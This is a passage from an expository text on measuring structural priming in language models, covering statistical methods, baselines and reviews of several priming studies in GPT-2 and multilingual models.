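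Choosing a region is harder in a crossed design, where the two targets may begin with the same words. Jumelet and colleagues used pairs such as "The girl gave the ball to the boy" (prepositional) and "The girl gave the boy the ball" (double object). They computed a context effect for each token, with a prime in the other structure as the control. These effects add up to the context effect for the sentence.

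Both targets begin with "The girl gave the". Up to that point the model receives identical text after a given prime, so it gives identical probabilities. But the prepositional prime is the test context for one target and the control for the other, which reverses the subtraction. The scores for the two targets are therefore exact opposites on these words. They show which prime makes the opening more probable and contain no information about whether matching structures help. Here is an invented example:

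| | Context effect on the prepositional target (bits) | Context effect on the double-object target (bits) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The girl gave the" | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Remaining words | +0.5 | +0.9 | 0.7 |
| Whole sentence | −0.1 | +1.5 | 0.7 |

Only the double-object target seems to benefit from a matching prime when surprisal is measured over the whole sentence, but both targets do when it is measured only over the words after the structures diverge. The mean of the two effects, which measures congruence, is the same for both regions because the contributions of the shared words cancel. The choice of region therefore matters most when researchers interpret the two effects separately or count how many items show both.

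Jumelet and colleagues tested eight models released between 2019 and 2023 on pairs of primes and targets from Sinclair and colleagues' corpus that had no words in common. Over whole sentences, the effects on the two targets correlated at between −0.72 and −0.77, depending on the model. Only 26 to 38% of items had a positive effect for both structures. In Llama-2-chat, measuring only from the point where the targets diverge weakened the correlation from −0.76 to −0.52. The targets' shared opening therefore explains part of the negative correlation, but a considerable part remains.

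The token scores also showed where the structure had its effect. The first word that differs is a noun, *ball* or *boy*, which already indicates the structure because people usually give things to people. The effect at this noun still favored one structure, and it was most consistent and balanced one word later, at *to* or *the*. Measuring only the noun would have underestimated the effect. When the prime and target shared nouns, the increase occurred only on the repeated nouns, which suggests that it came from repetition rather than structure.

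To find out what predicts the size of the effect, Jumelet and colleagues fitted a regression for each structure to 30,000 items, measuring from the point of divergence. These are some of the coefficients:

| Predictor | Prepositional target | Double-object target |
|---|---|---|
| Same verb in prime and target | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Same determiners, such as *the* | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Same preposition | 1.03 | 0.24 |
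| Surprisal of the prime with the matching structure | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Surprisal of the prime with the other structure | −0.26 | −0.33 |

Shared words were the strongest predictors. Sharing a preposition had a large effect on prepositional targets, whereas studies of people have found that structural priming does not depend on repeating such words. Anyone testing a model therefore has to guard against shared function words as well as shared content words.

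More surprising primes again had larger effects, as they do in people. A surprising prime with the matching structure increased the context effect, and a surprising prime with the other structure reduced it. A prime also had more influence when its verb appeared in the structure that was less likely for that verb, according to the model's probabilities.

The regressions explained only 26% of the variance for prepositional targets and 23% for double-object targets. The published output also shows that neither fit converged, meaning the software stopped before reaching a final solution. The coefficients are therefore better evidence of which factors matter than of exactly how much each contributes.

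## Testing the difference against chance and against simpler models

A model with fixed weights gives the same surprisals every time it reads the same text, so chance enters a comparison mainly through the choice of items. A researcher who tests 40 sentences about occupations wants to learn about such sentences in general, and 40 others would have given a somewhat different average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Researchers can then test whether an effect is larger than chance would plausibly produce. They can also run the same test on a much simpler model to find out whether the effect has a trivial cause.

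### A worked example with eight items

An item is a target with its test context and its control context. It contributes one number to the analysis, its context effect, however many words the target has. These values are invented:

| Item | Surprisal after control context (bits) | Surprisal after test context (bits) | Context effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4 | 29.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
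| 3 | 38.2 | 38.8 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 41.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 35.0 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 22.3 | 22.6 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 31.25 | 30.25 | 1.0 |

The squared deviations of the eight effects from their mean add up to 10.08. Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely the effects scatter:

s = √(10.08 / 7) = 1.2 bits.

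The standard error measures how much the mean would vary from one sample of eight items to another:

SE = s / √n = 1.2 / √8 = 0.42 bits.

For large samples, the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.17 to 1.83 bits. With only eight items, the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain, so the t distribution replaces 1.96 with 2.365, and the interval widens to −0.003 to 2.003 bits, which just includes zero. Six of the eight effects are positive, but eight flips of a fair coin would give six or more heads 14% of the time. These results suggest an effect, but eight items are too few to establish one.

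To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of δ bits, a researcher needs about (2.8 × s / δ)² items, where s is the standard deviation of the surprisal differences across items. If s is 1.2 bits, that is about 45 items for an effect of 0.5 bits and about 280 for 0.2 bits.

We analyze the paired differences because surprisal varies far more across targets than the effects do. If we treated the two columns of surprisals as separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be eight times as large, at 3.4 bits, and we couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. Miller recommends pairing when comparing two models on the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies when comparing two contexts with the same targets.

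### Items that share contexts, words or templates

A single context may have some peculiarity that affects its target, so it is better to pair each target with several. Sinclair and colleagues' ten primes for each of 1,500 targets give 15,000 differences per structure, but the ten that share a target are not independent. If the primes are drawn separately for each target, the variance of the overall mean is

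(V_targets + V_contexts / K) / n,

where n is the number of targets, K is the number of contexts per target, V_targets is the variance between targets, and V_contexts is the variance between contexts of the same target. Suppose both variances are 1 and there are 100 targets. Going from one context per target to ten lowers the standard error from 0.14 to 0.105 bits, but no number of contexts can lower it below 0.10. Only more targets can do that.

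Psycholinguists have long warned against ignoring variation between items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the problem with two possible titles for an imaginary brain study. One reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. The second claim requires evidence that the result would hold for other nouns and verbs. In 1973 Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the mistake of assuming that it would, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the warning to tests of GPT-4. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that tests that ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

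A **mixed-effects model** is a regression that estimates such variation along with the average effect. For context effects, it can take the form

context effect = overall mean + target deviation + context deviation + template deviation + remainder.

The deviations for individual targets, contexts and templates are called random effects, because the regression treats these items as samples from larger populations. If the regression predicts raw surprisals instead of differences, it needs a random slope to let the context effect vary between items, because a random intercept lets only the overall surprisal vary. According to *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, leaving out variation in the effect can raise the false positive rate from 5% to between 20 and 50%, even with random intercepts.

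Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommend including every random effect that the design justifies. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that including them all can make real effects harder to detect, and prefer a structure that the data can support. In a test of one context effect, the variation of that effect between items should be the last random effect removed.

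A **bootstrap** estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing items from the original sample, allowing repeats, until each new sample is as large as the original. The researcher computes the mean of each new sample, and after several thousand rounds the middle 95% of these means gives a 95% confidence interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for simple averages but useful for complicated designs. Ding paired each prime with 78 to 92 targets, then resampled primes and targets independently so that the intervals reflect both sources of variation. When averaging over models, Ding used the same resampled items for every model because all the models were given the same sentences.

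Related items have to stay together during resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, and the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples any group of related items as a unit.

### Why thousands of sentences can mislead

Templates make it easy to generate thousands of sentences, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose 10,000 items have a mean context effect of 0.03 bits and, as before, a standard deviation of 1.2 bits. The standard error is 0.012 bits, so the mean is 2.5 standard errors from zero. But on average the test context makes the target only 2% more probable, and if the effects follow a bell curve, just 51% of them are positive.

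The standard error is also too small if sentences from the same template behave alike. For equal groups of m items whose effects have a correlation of ρ, Miller's formula for clustered data multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If the 10,000 sentences come from 20 templates and ρ is 0.1, the factor is √(1 + 499 × 0.1), or 7.1. The standard error rises to 0.086 bits, as if there were about 200 independent items, and the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions in real evaluations increased the standard error by factors of 1.1 to 3.

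The simplest safeguard is to average the effects within each template and treat the averages as the observations. Pairs that share words need similar care. The sentences about giving in Sinclair and colleagues' corpus use only 16 verbs, so even 15,000 pairs provide limited evidence about verbs in general.

Testing many models, relations or parts of the target also produces false positives, because one test in 20 will be significant at the 5% level even if no effect exists. *evalci* corrects for every comparison made, including those a researcher might leave out of a paper. Choosing the analysis in advance also helps. Ding defined the main comparison after looking at two models, so the confirmation came from items set aside earlier and from predictions recorded before the data were collected. Some of those predictions failed.

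### Judging the size of an effect

Bits per word give a first idea of how large an effect is. If the targets in the worked example have five words each, the mean effect of 1.0 bit is 0.2 bits per word. A 1.0-bit effect doubles the probability of the whole target, but makes each word only about 1.15 times as probable on average.

Such figures are easier to interpret when compared with a reference effect. Sinclair and colleagues measured the effect of repeating the target verbatim, which they treat as a ceiling because language models readily repeat whole sentences. In GPT-2 Large, the ceiling in log probability was 2.5 for active sentences, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for sentences like "threw the pot to the lady" and 10.1 for sentences like "threw the lady the pot". An effect of 0.5 would therefore be 20% of the ceiling for an active sentence but only 5% for one like "threw the lady the pot". The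 ceiling also depends on the control. Theirs repeats most of the target's words, and an unrelated control would give a higher ceiling, so researchers should use the same kind of control for the ceiling as for the effect.

The reference can also be closer to the relation under study. Ding used a sentence in which the noun really is the object of the verb, and a discarded object reading had 76% of that sentence's effect. In a second experiment, the primes resembled "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", where *the solution* at first looks like the object of *forgot*. The average effect was 0.03 nats, compared with 0.03 to 0.20 nats for a real object in such a prime. Even the real object had a small effect because the primes and targets had different structures.

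The percentage of items with an effect in the predicted direction shows how consistent the effect is. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after a matching prime than after the other prime for 60.5% of active targets, 65.4% and 72.1% of the two types of sentences about giving, and 81.0% of passives. This percentage ignores the size of each effect, so it should accompany the mean.

Effects on generated text can rank differently by relative change than by absolute change. Pucci and colleagues found that priming raised the frequency of the rarer structure, "gave the man the book", by a larger factor, but raised that of "gave the book to the man" by more percentage points. To illustrate with invented numbers, a rise from 2% to 6% triples the frequency but adds only 4 points, while a rise from 20% to 30% adds 10 points but multiplies the frequency by only 1.5. A context effect in bits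 is a relative measure, so the change in the rarer structure will look larger.

### A priming result that simpler models reproduced

Prasad and colleagues tested whether language models represent sentence structure. They used 75 LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network that was common before transformers. The models varied in size and were trained on 2, 10 or 20 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

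The experiment compared seven sentence structures. Five had relative clauses, such as "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country" and "The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings". The other two joined verbs with *and*, as in "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country". Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20 sentences with one structure, then tested it on all seven. The training and test sentences shared no nouns or verbs, and optional adjectives and adverbs varied the word order.

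For all seven structures, surprisal fell more when the test sentences had the structure used in fine-tuning. The published coefficients imply that the drop was larger by 0.20 to 0.51 per word. Fine-tuning on one kind of relative clause also lowered surprisal more for other kinds than for sentences joined by *and*. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the models organize sentences by abstract properties.

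Every coefficient was at least 100 times its standard error. The regressions allowed for variation between lists of sentences and between training corpora, but not between individual test sentences, so these standard errors may be too small. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a pattern this consistent.

As a baseline, Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned untrained models on the same 20 sentences. These models could learn only from words that the two sets shared, such as *that* and *by*, yet they also grouped the sentences by structure. Trained models did so more strongly when the sentences had the same kind of relative clause. But trained and untrained models did not differ on the broad contrast between relative clauses and sentences joined by *and*, probably because the word *and* was enough to identify the second group.

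Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two stronger baselines. The first was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of sequences of up to four words. It can learn that *the* often follows *that*, but it can't represent how the parts of a sentence fit together. Kodner and Gupta trained 20 such models on small amounts of text so that 20 more sentences would affect their predictions. Surprisal fell more for the matching structure in six of the seven types. The exception was the passive relative clause, as in "The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee".

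For the second baseline, Kodner and Gupta fine-tuned the LSTMs on scrambled versions of the 20 sentences, which kept the words but destroyed the structure, then tested them on normal sentences. The matching type again had the larger drop in six of seven types. This time the exception was one of the two types joined by *and*. The passive type, which had been the exception with the n-gram models, showed the largest relative difference.

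Both baselines also reproduced the finding that matching features add up. Relative clauses can share being passive, as in "welcomed by the employee", and they can share the omission of *that*. Subtracting the published averages for sentences that match in neither feature from those that match in both gives:

| Model | Extra drop in surprisal when both features match |
|---|---|
| LSTMs fine-tuned on normal sentences | 0.31 |
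| LSTMs fine-tuned on scrambled sentences | 0.22 |
| N-gram models | 0.04 |

Scrambled sentences produced about 70% of the original difference. Some of the difference should remain after scrambling, because a scrambled passive still contains *by*, and a scrambled full relative clause still contains *that*. Kodner and Gupta also point to similarities between the content words, since verbs that make sense in one structure may occur in similar contexts elsewhere.

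### What the baselines rule out

A test can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose 95% of models that represent syntax would pass a test, and 90% of models that don't would pass too. Passing then multiplies the odds that a model represents syntax by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If only 5% of models that don't represent syntax passed, the factor would be 19. An n-gram model doesn't represent syntax but passed in six of seven types, so a pass in those types cannot establish that an LSTM represents syntax.

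The results from the scrambled condition show only that fine-tuning can produce the pattern without any information about sentence structure. They don't show that a model without syntax can produce it, because the LSTMs had already learned syntax from ordinary text.

The two baselines don't show that the original LSTMs lacked syntax, because both had smaller effects and syntactic structure could have contributed to the difference. Kodner and Gupta suspect that the LSTMs instead combined word order with similarities between words. They note that the baselines failed on different types, so at least one succeeded on each of the seven. These results don't settle the question, and a test would need a baseline that has both kinds of information but no syntax, such as an LSTM fine-tuned on sentences cut into short phrases and reassembled in random order.

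The sizes of the drops in surprisal are also hard to compare across models. An n-gram model may change less than an LSTM after adapting to 20 sentences simply because it learns differently. Prasad and colleagues therefore divided the drop for matching sentences by the drop for others. This ratio removes differences in how readily models adapt, provided that those differences change both drops by the same factor.

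Kodner and Gupta's main criticism is that the original test required a larger drop for matching sentences but didn't specify how much larger. A better criterion is that the model's effect exceeds the baseline's on the same items. To check this, the researcher subtracts the baseline's effect from the model's for each item, then computes an interval for the mean difference. Finding a significant effect for the model but not for the baseline isn't enough, because the two effects may be nearly equal. Later studies of structural priming also changed the materials, for instance by removing shared function words.

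### Choosing a baseline for other relations

The best baseline can use the cues behind the rival explanation but not the relation under study. An n-gram model suited the fine-tuning experiment, but it is nearly useless when the prime appears only in the context. A four-gram model predicts each word from the previous three, so the context has no effect on its surprisal from the fourth word of the target onwards. It would fail the test because of this limit, regardless of why the larger model succeeded.

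| Relation under study | Simpler explanation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence structure | Shared or similar words | The same model with both contexts scrambled |
| Same sentence structure, after fine-tuning | Short word sequences | An n-gram model fine-tuned on the same sentences |
| A fact stated earlier | Repetition | A cache model, which raises the probability of recent words |
| A person's occupation | Association between words | A score based only on how similar the words in the context and target are |
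| Agreement between distant words | Position in the sentence | A rule such as "agree with the first noun" |
| Anything learned in training | The model's architecture or the test materials | The same model with random weights |

Scrambling both contexts is a useful baseline, even though a scrambled passage makes a poor control. It tests whether the difference between the contexts remains without the original word order. If the two contexts contain exactly the same words, as in the example with Maria and Paul, any score that ignores word order gives a context effect of zero. A strict control context therefore rules out word choice alone as the explanation for a difference, which is part of what the baseline tests.

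Simple models also do well on many tests that compare grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) trained five-word n-gram models on the same child-directed speech that was used to train a small transformer. On 11 of the 23 template-based tests in Zorro, an n-gram model based on either words or parts of speech beat the transformer. Handwritten rules averaged 94% and scored 100% on 14 tests. One rule was to choose the sentence whose third-to-last word is *the*.

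A model's success on a test is more informative when the baseline scores near chance, as it largely did in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words such as *ever* that usually need a negative context. N-gram models averaged 63.2% on it, where guessing would give 50%, so we could conclude little from a larger model scoring 65% on such a test.

Even when an n-gram model fails a test, a different shortcut may work. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe sentences in which another noun stands between the subject and its verb. An n-gram model scores far below chance on them because it makes the verb agree with the nearer noun. Larger models do much better, but they may not be identifying the subject. The subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so a model that made every verb agree with the first noun would get them all right.

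## A worked study: does sentence structure carry over to the next sentence?

English often allows two sentence structures for the same event, such as the active and the passive. Another pair is the double-object form, as in "The guest threw the lady the pot", and the prepositional-object form, as in "The guest threw the pot to the lady". Both versions mean nearly the same thing, so a researcher can change a prime's structure without changing its content, then measure whether the next sentence becomes more probable when its structure matches the prime's.

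The fine-tuning experiments could not settle whether models carry structure over, because Kodner and Gupta got much the same results with scrambled sentences. Sinclair and colleagues put the prime in the context instead of fine-tuning on it, and they controlled the words much more tightly.

### Building the sentence pairs

Their corpus, PRIME-LM, contains about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets. It has a core set, with 1,500 targets per structure and ten primes for each target, and a series of variants that each change one property. They generated the sentences from templates with 119 nouns, 48 verbs for the active and passive sentences, and 16 verbs for the sentences about giving. All these words are among the 5,000 most common in a large corpus of American English, which limits the influence of word frequency.

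In the core set, a prime and its target share no nouns or verbs. Sinclair and colleagues also used a database of people's word associations to exclude related words. If the prime uses *a*, the target uses *the*, and if one sentence about giving uses *for*, the other uses *to*. For example, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "The professor sent the tea to the band" have no words in common.

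The effect of structure is harder to isolate with active and passive sentences, because all the passives contain *by*. For example, the prime "The beer was purchased by the nurse" shares *by* with the target "An engine is wrapped by a colonel", but the control "The nurse purchased the beer" does not. Contextual entrainment could make the passive target more probable after the passive prime even if structure had no effect, so the sentences about giving are the cleaner test.

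The two primes about giving still differ in length and final noun, but the crossed design cancels any general advantage this gives one of them.

### Results for the core set

Sinclair and colleagues tested 11 transformer models: five versions of GPT-2, three of DialoGPT and three of GPT-Neo. Most had a positive context effect for most structures, but only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL had one for all four. In the smaller GPT-2 models, a matching prime about giving helped only double-object targets. Larger models did not have larger effects overall. The effects were more balanced in larger GPT-2 models, but the larger DialoGPT models became biased towards the double-object form.

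In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime in 60.5% of active pairs and 81.0% of passive pairs, and the percentages for the two forms for giving fell between these. If structure made no difference, each percentage would be close to 50. Even if we count only the 1,500 targets as independent, the standard error is at most 1.3 percentage points, so the choice of targets is unlikely to explain the lowest figure.

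The passive has the highest percentage, for at least two possible reasons. One is that passives are rarer than actives in English, and improbable primes tend to have more influence, which Zhou and colleagues call the inverse frequency effect. Another is that *by* occurs in both the passive prime and the passive target. The core set can't separate these explanations.

Two older LSTM models showed no notable priming. Their developers had trained them on sentences in shuffled order, so they could not learn that people tend to repeat structures from one sentence to the next. This suggests that priming in the transformers depends on training with connected text, though the difference in architecture could also explain it. Three masked models, including BERT, gave biased results. Sinclair and colleagues suspect that these models rely less on the prime because they have access to the rest of the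 target.

### Similar, repeated and nonsensical words

The remaining experiments used only GPT-2 Large, which Sinclair and colleagues selected because it was among the models most susceptible to priming. The results may not hold for models with weaker or less balanced effects.

In one variant, the prime and target contain **similar words**, as in "The chief struck the mayor" followed by "A bishop was beaten by a hero". A similar verb increased the context effect about as much as similar nouns did. Making all the content words similar added little more, except for double-object targets. The increase was smallest for prepositional-object targets.

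Association alone would not produce this increase. The test context and the control contain the same content words, so a link between *struck* and *beaten* should help the target after both. But the word positions differ. A passive prime about drinking wine begins with *wine*, just as a passive target about preparing beer begins with *beer*. The active control ends with *wine*. The model might associate words more strongly when they occupy similar positions, or similar words might strengthen the influence of structure itself. Sinclair and colleagues say their experiments cannot distinguish an improved structural match from a separate influence of the words.

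**Repeated words** had a larger effect. Repeating the verb, as in "A woman used a computer" before "The iron was used by the father", increased priming more than repeating one noun or all of them. But for active and double-object targets, repeating only function words such as *the* increased priming the most. Repeating the whole target had a larger effect than any of these partial repetitions.

The double-object result is surprising because both primes about giving contain three determiners and the double-object target has no preposition to copy. The number of repeated words therefore can't explain the increase, but their order might. In "threw the lady the pot", a determiner directly follows a noun, whereas in "threw the pot to the lady" a preposition separates them. A model that copied the arrangement of determiners would favor the matching structure.

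To test **implausible primes**, Sinclair and colleagues chose nouns that did not suit the verb, which gave grammatical nonsense such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". The context effect shrank but remained positive for passive and double-object targets, and became negative for active and prepositional-object targets. By the researchers' criteria for the core set, this result is biased and is poor evidence of priming. People show structural priming even after nonsensical sentences, so the effect seems to depend more on plausible meaning in GPT-2 Large than in people.

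### Distance and number of primes

Sinclair and colleagues also tested whether priming fades with distance and grows with the number of primes. To test distance, they placed one matching prime at different positions in a context of four sentences. The other three were short, such as "he did remain", and shared no content with the prime or the target. The effect was much larger when the prime was close to the target. At the greatest distance, it was still fairly large for active and passive targets but had dropped sharply for the sentences about giving.

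To vary the **number of primes**, they put one to five matching primes before the target. The effect grew with each added prime for all four structures.

In both experiments, however, the control was a single mismatched prime with no other text. The longer test contexts could change the target's probability for reasons unrelated to structure. These invented surprisals for a prepositional-object target show how much the control can matter:

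| Text before the target | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|
| One double-object prime | 60.0 |
| One prepositional-object prime | 59.4 |
| Five double-object primes | 56.8 |
| Five prepositional-object primes | 55.7 |

With one prime, the context effect is 60.0 − 59.4 = 0.6 bits. If we compare five matching primes with one mismatched prime, as Sinclair and colleagues did, the effect is 60.0 − 55.7 = 4.3 bits, about seven times as large. If we compare them with five mismatched primes instead, it is only 56.8 − 55.7 = 1.1 bits. The other 3.2 bits come from adding four short sentences about giving, whatever their structure.

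The distance experiment has a milder version of this problem. Its test contexts all have the same length, so length can't explain why the effect falls as the prime moves away. But a sentence about giving may make another sentence about giving more probable regardless of structure, and that influence should also fade with distance. Because the mismatched prime always stays next to the target, the measured decline includes any fading of this influence. A better control would put the mismatched prime in the same position as the matched one, among the same filler sentences.

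### Priming from one language to another

If the prime and target are in different languages, they share few words or none, so repetition is a much less likely explanation. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) took eight experiments originally run on bilingual people and repeated them on seven multilingual models. The experiments paired English with Dutch, Spanish, German, Greek or Polish. The researchers also ran four of them with the prime and target languages swapped, which made 12 tests.

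Instead of a context effect for each target, they calculated how the model divides its probability between the two target structures. They illustrate this with made-up probabilities:

| | Prepositional-object target | Double-object target | Share of the prepositional-object target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a double-object prime | 0.03 | 0.02 | 60% |
| After a prepositional-object prime | 0.04 | 0.01 | 80% |

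The rise from 60% to 80% counts as priming. It combines two context effects: log₂(0.04/0.03), or 0.42 bits, for the prepositional-object target and log₂(0.02/0.01), or 1 bit, for the double-object target. Their sum, 1.42 bits, equals the change in the log odds of the prepositional-object target, whose odds rise from 1.5:1 to 4:1. This measure cancels any general advantage of one prime, as a crossed design does. But it can't show whether both structures benefit, so a result that Sinclair and colleagues would call biased could look the same as a symmetrical one.

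In eight of the 12 tests, most of the models showed a significant effect. It was most consistent between English and Dutch. From German to English, only the largest XGLM model, with 7.5 billion parameters, showed a significant effect, and from English to Polish only one model did.

Michaelov and colleagues also ran four tests within a single language, two in Mandarin and one each in Dutch and Greek. All seven models showed significant priming in all four, including two PolyLM models not trained on Greek. These two models showed no priming between Greek and English in either direction. Their priming within Greek probably came from the word *apó*, which appeared in all the Greek passives and which the models could repeat without knowing the language. Priming within a language may therefore come from a single shared function word, even when it is significant in every model.

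Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, controlled their models' training data. They trained 16 small models, each with 124 million parameters, on English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. They trained each model on only its first language for the first half of training, then on either an equal mix of both languages or only the second language. Half of the models started with English and half with the other language.

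In a model trained first on English, priming from English to Dutch was absent before training on Dutch began and stable as early as 600 steps later, after about 4.9 million tokens of Dutch. The test sentences were the same throughout, so the effect did not come from names, spellings or sentence lengths that a model could match without knowing Dutch.

Models trained on the mix of languages consistently showed priming when the target was in English, whichever language they had learned first. When the prime was in English, the effect was significant for only two of the five sets of sentences, one Dutch and one Greek. Researchers have often found stronger priming from the first language to the second in bilingual people. But English was usually the participants' second language, so Arnett and colleagues suspect that English targets may explain the human pattern too.

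They suggest that word order matters more in English than in Polish or Greek, which express more information through word endings. Greek, for instance, marks the passive on the verb itself. They also acknowledge that the other languages' training text may have contained some English, which could strengthen priming with English targets.

Priming across languages doesn't prove that a model uses one shared representation for both languages. Michaelov and colleagues point out that sentences with similar structures tend to follow one another in ordinary text. A model could learn that one structure often follows another while representing them separately. It is less likely to learn this across languages, but text that switches between languages could teach it the same association.

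### Carrying over errors

Priming can also make grammatical errors more likely. When Sinha and colleagues put many ungrammatical sentences before a test sentence with the same construction, models assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical version of the test sentence than to the grammatical one. For example, after many sentences in which the verb didn't agree with its subject, they tended to assign a higher probability to the version with another agreement error.

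As contexts got longer, grammatical ones helped more and ungrammatical ones did more harm. Both versions of the sentence followed the same context, so the added length alone could not favor either one. This makes the result better evidence that priming accumulates than the experiment with one to five primes. Errors in the context affected larger models more strongly, but larger models did not benefit more from grammatical sentences.

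Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern with pairs of sentences in which one was more stereotypical than the other. They attribute their results to in-context learning. A model can therefore carry over a structure without treating it as correct, and it can carry over properties other than grammar.

### Priming in text that models write

Even if a prime makes a sentence more probable, the sentence may still be too improbable for a model to ever write. Pucci and colleagues therefore gave seven base models a prime and the first words of a second sentence, such as "The student sent the", and had them finish it. These words leave the structure open, because the final *the* could introduce either the thing sent or the recipient. The models came from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families and had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters.

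The table shows how often the models completed the sentence with each structure, averaged over the seven models' published rates. The other completions, such as "The student sent the letter", had neither structure.

| Text before the unfinished sentence | Prepositional-object completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
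| A prepositional-object prime | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| A double-object prime | 19.9% | 9.0% |

Much of the increase does not depend on matching structure. Prepositional-object completions more than doubled even after a double-object prime, probably because any sentence about giving makes another one more likely. Matching structure added a further 7.4 percentage points. Comparing only completions with one of the two structures leaves out the general rise in sentences about giving. Among these, the share of double-object completions was 14% after a prepositional-object prime and 31% after a double-object prime.

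The percentages are approximate because Pucci and colleagues used a classifier to label the completions. The classifier agreed with human labels 86 to 90% of the time in the three models they checked, but most completions had neither structure and were easier to classify. Of the completions it labeled prepositional-object, 28 to 50% actually had another structure. A prime containing *to* might also lead a model to use *to* in another construction, which the classifier could mistake for a match.

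Results were weaker in a smaller sample labelled by people. Compared with a prime that had neither structure, a double-object prime changed the rate of double-object completions by −2, −1 and +4 percentage points in the three models. With 100 completions per condition, the sample was too small to detect a modest effect on such a rare structure.

Priming was stronger when the second sentence began with a person from the first, as in "gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". Repeating the person raised double-object completions after double-object primes from 9.0% to 21.2%, and prepositional-object completions after prepositional-object primes from 27.3% to 33.3%. Pucci and colleagues describe this as an effect of coherence, but the repeated noun may be responsible. The comparison also includes only matching primes, so a coherent context might have made both structures more common whatever the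 prime.

Completions that matched the prime's structure also repeated more of its words and were closer to it in meaning. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a prepositional-object sentence has to contain a preposition. Pucci and colleagues conclude that structural and lexical repetition occur together but do not claim to know which causes the other.

Conversation is a less artificial setting, but the control is looser. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analyzed replies that 16 Llama and Gemma models wrote in dialogues between people. Eberstadt measured how often a reply reused the previous speaker's grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of a determiner and a noun. In every model, the odds of reuse were two to four times as high for the previous turn as for a turn from another conversation. Eberstadt notes that this doesn't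 separate priming from continuity of topic.

In raw counts, instruction-tuned models reused more rules from the previous turn than base models did, but they also shared more rules with unrelated turns. Once Eberstadt accounted for how many different rules a reply contained, the instruction-tuned models' odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower than those of base models.

Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray and colleagues (2026) directly compared people and models in *Structural priming in humans and large language models*. According to Pucci and colleagues, the study found that models predict human priming less well when the prime and target share function words. This fits the strong effect of such words in GPT-2 Large and in the regressions by Jumelet and colleagues. For individual sentences, the effects in people and models can even have opposite signs. A model may therefore show priming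 on average, as people do, but respond differently to the same sentences.

### What kind of structure carries over

The core sentences about giving, which share no words with their primes, show that the structure of one sentence affects the probability of the next. Priming across languages supports this conclusion. The best explanation for Pucci and colleagues' results is that the effect also influences what newer models write.

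It is less clear which aspect of the arrangement matters, because the two forms differ in several ways. The prepositional-object form puts the thing before its recipient, while the double-object form puts the recipient first. A model could carry over this order without representing how words group into phrases. Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge this and use the term "structural priming" to include the order of participants and parts of speech.

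To test whether the model represents a sentence as phrases or only as a sequence of parts of speech, they lengthened one noun phrase in the prime, the target or both, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister". The added words should disrupt a match between sequences of parts of speech. They should make little difference to a match between phrases, because "a lady" and "a lady with a red bag" are both noun phrases. The context effect remained positive in every condition but became smaller in several. For example, a more complex prime clearly reduced the effect for passive targets but not for active ones.

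Sinclair and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 Large represents some hierarchical structure as well as word order. The evidence for hierarchy is weak because changing only one phrase leaves most of the sequence the same. For example, a passive still contains a form of *be*, a verb and *by* in the usual order. The participants also stay in the same order, so a model that tracked only this order would also pass the test.

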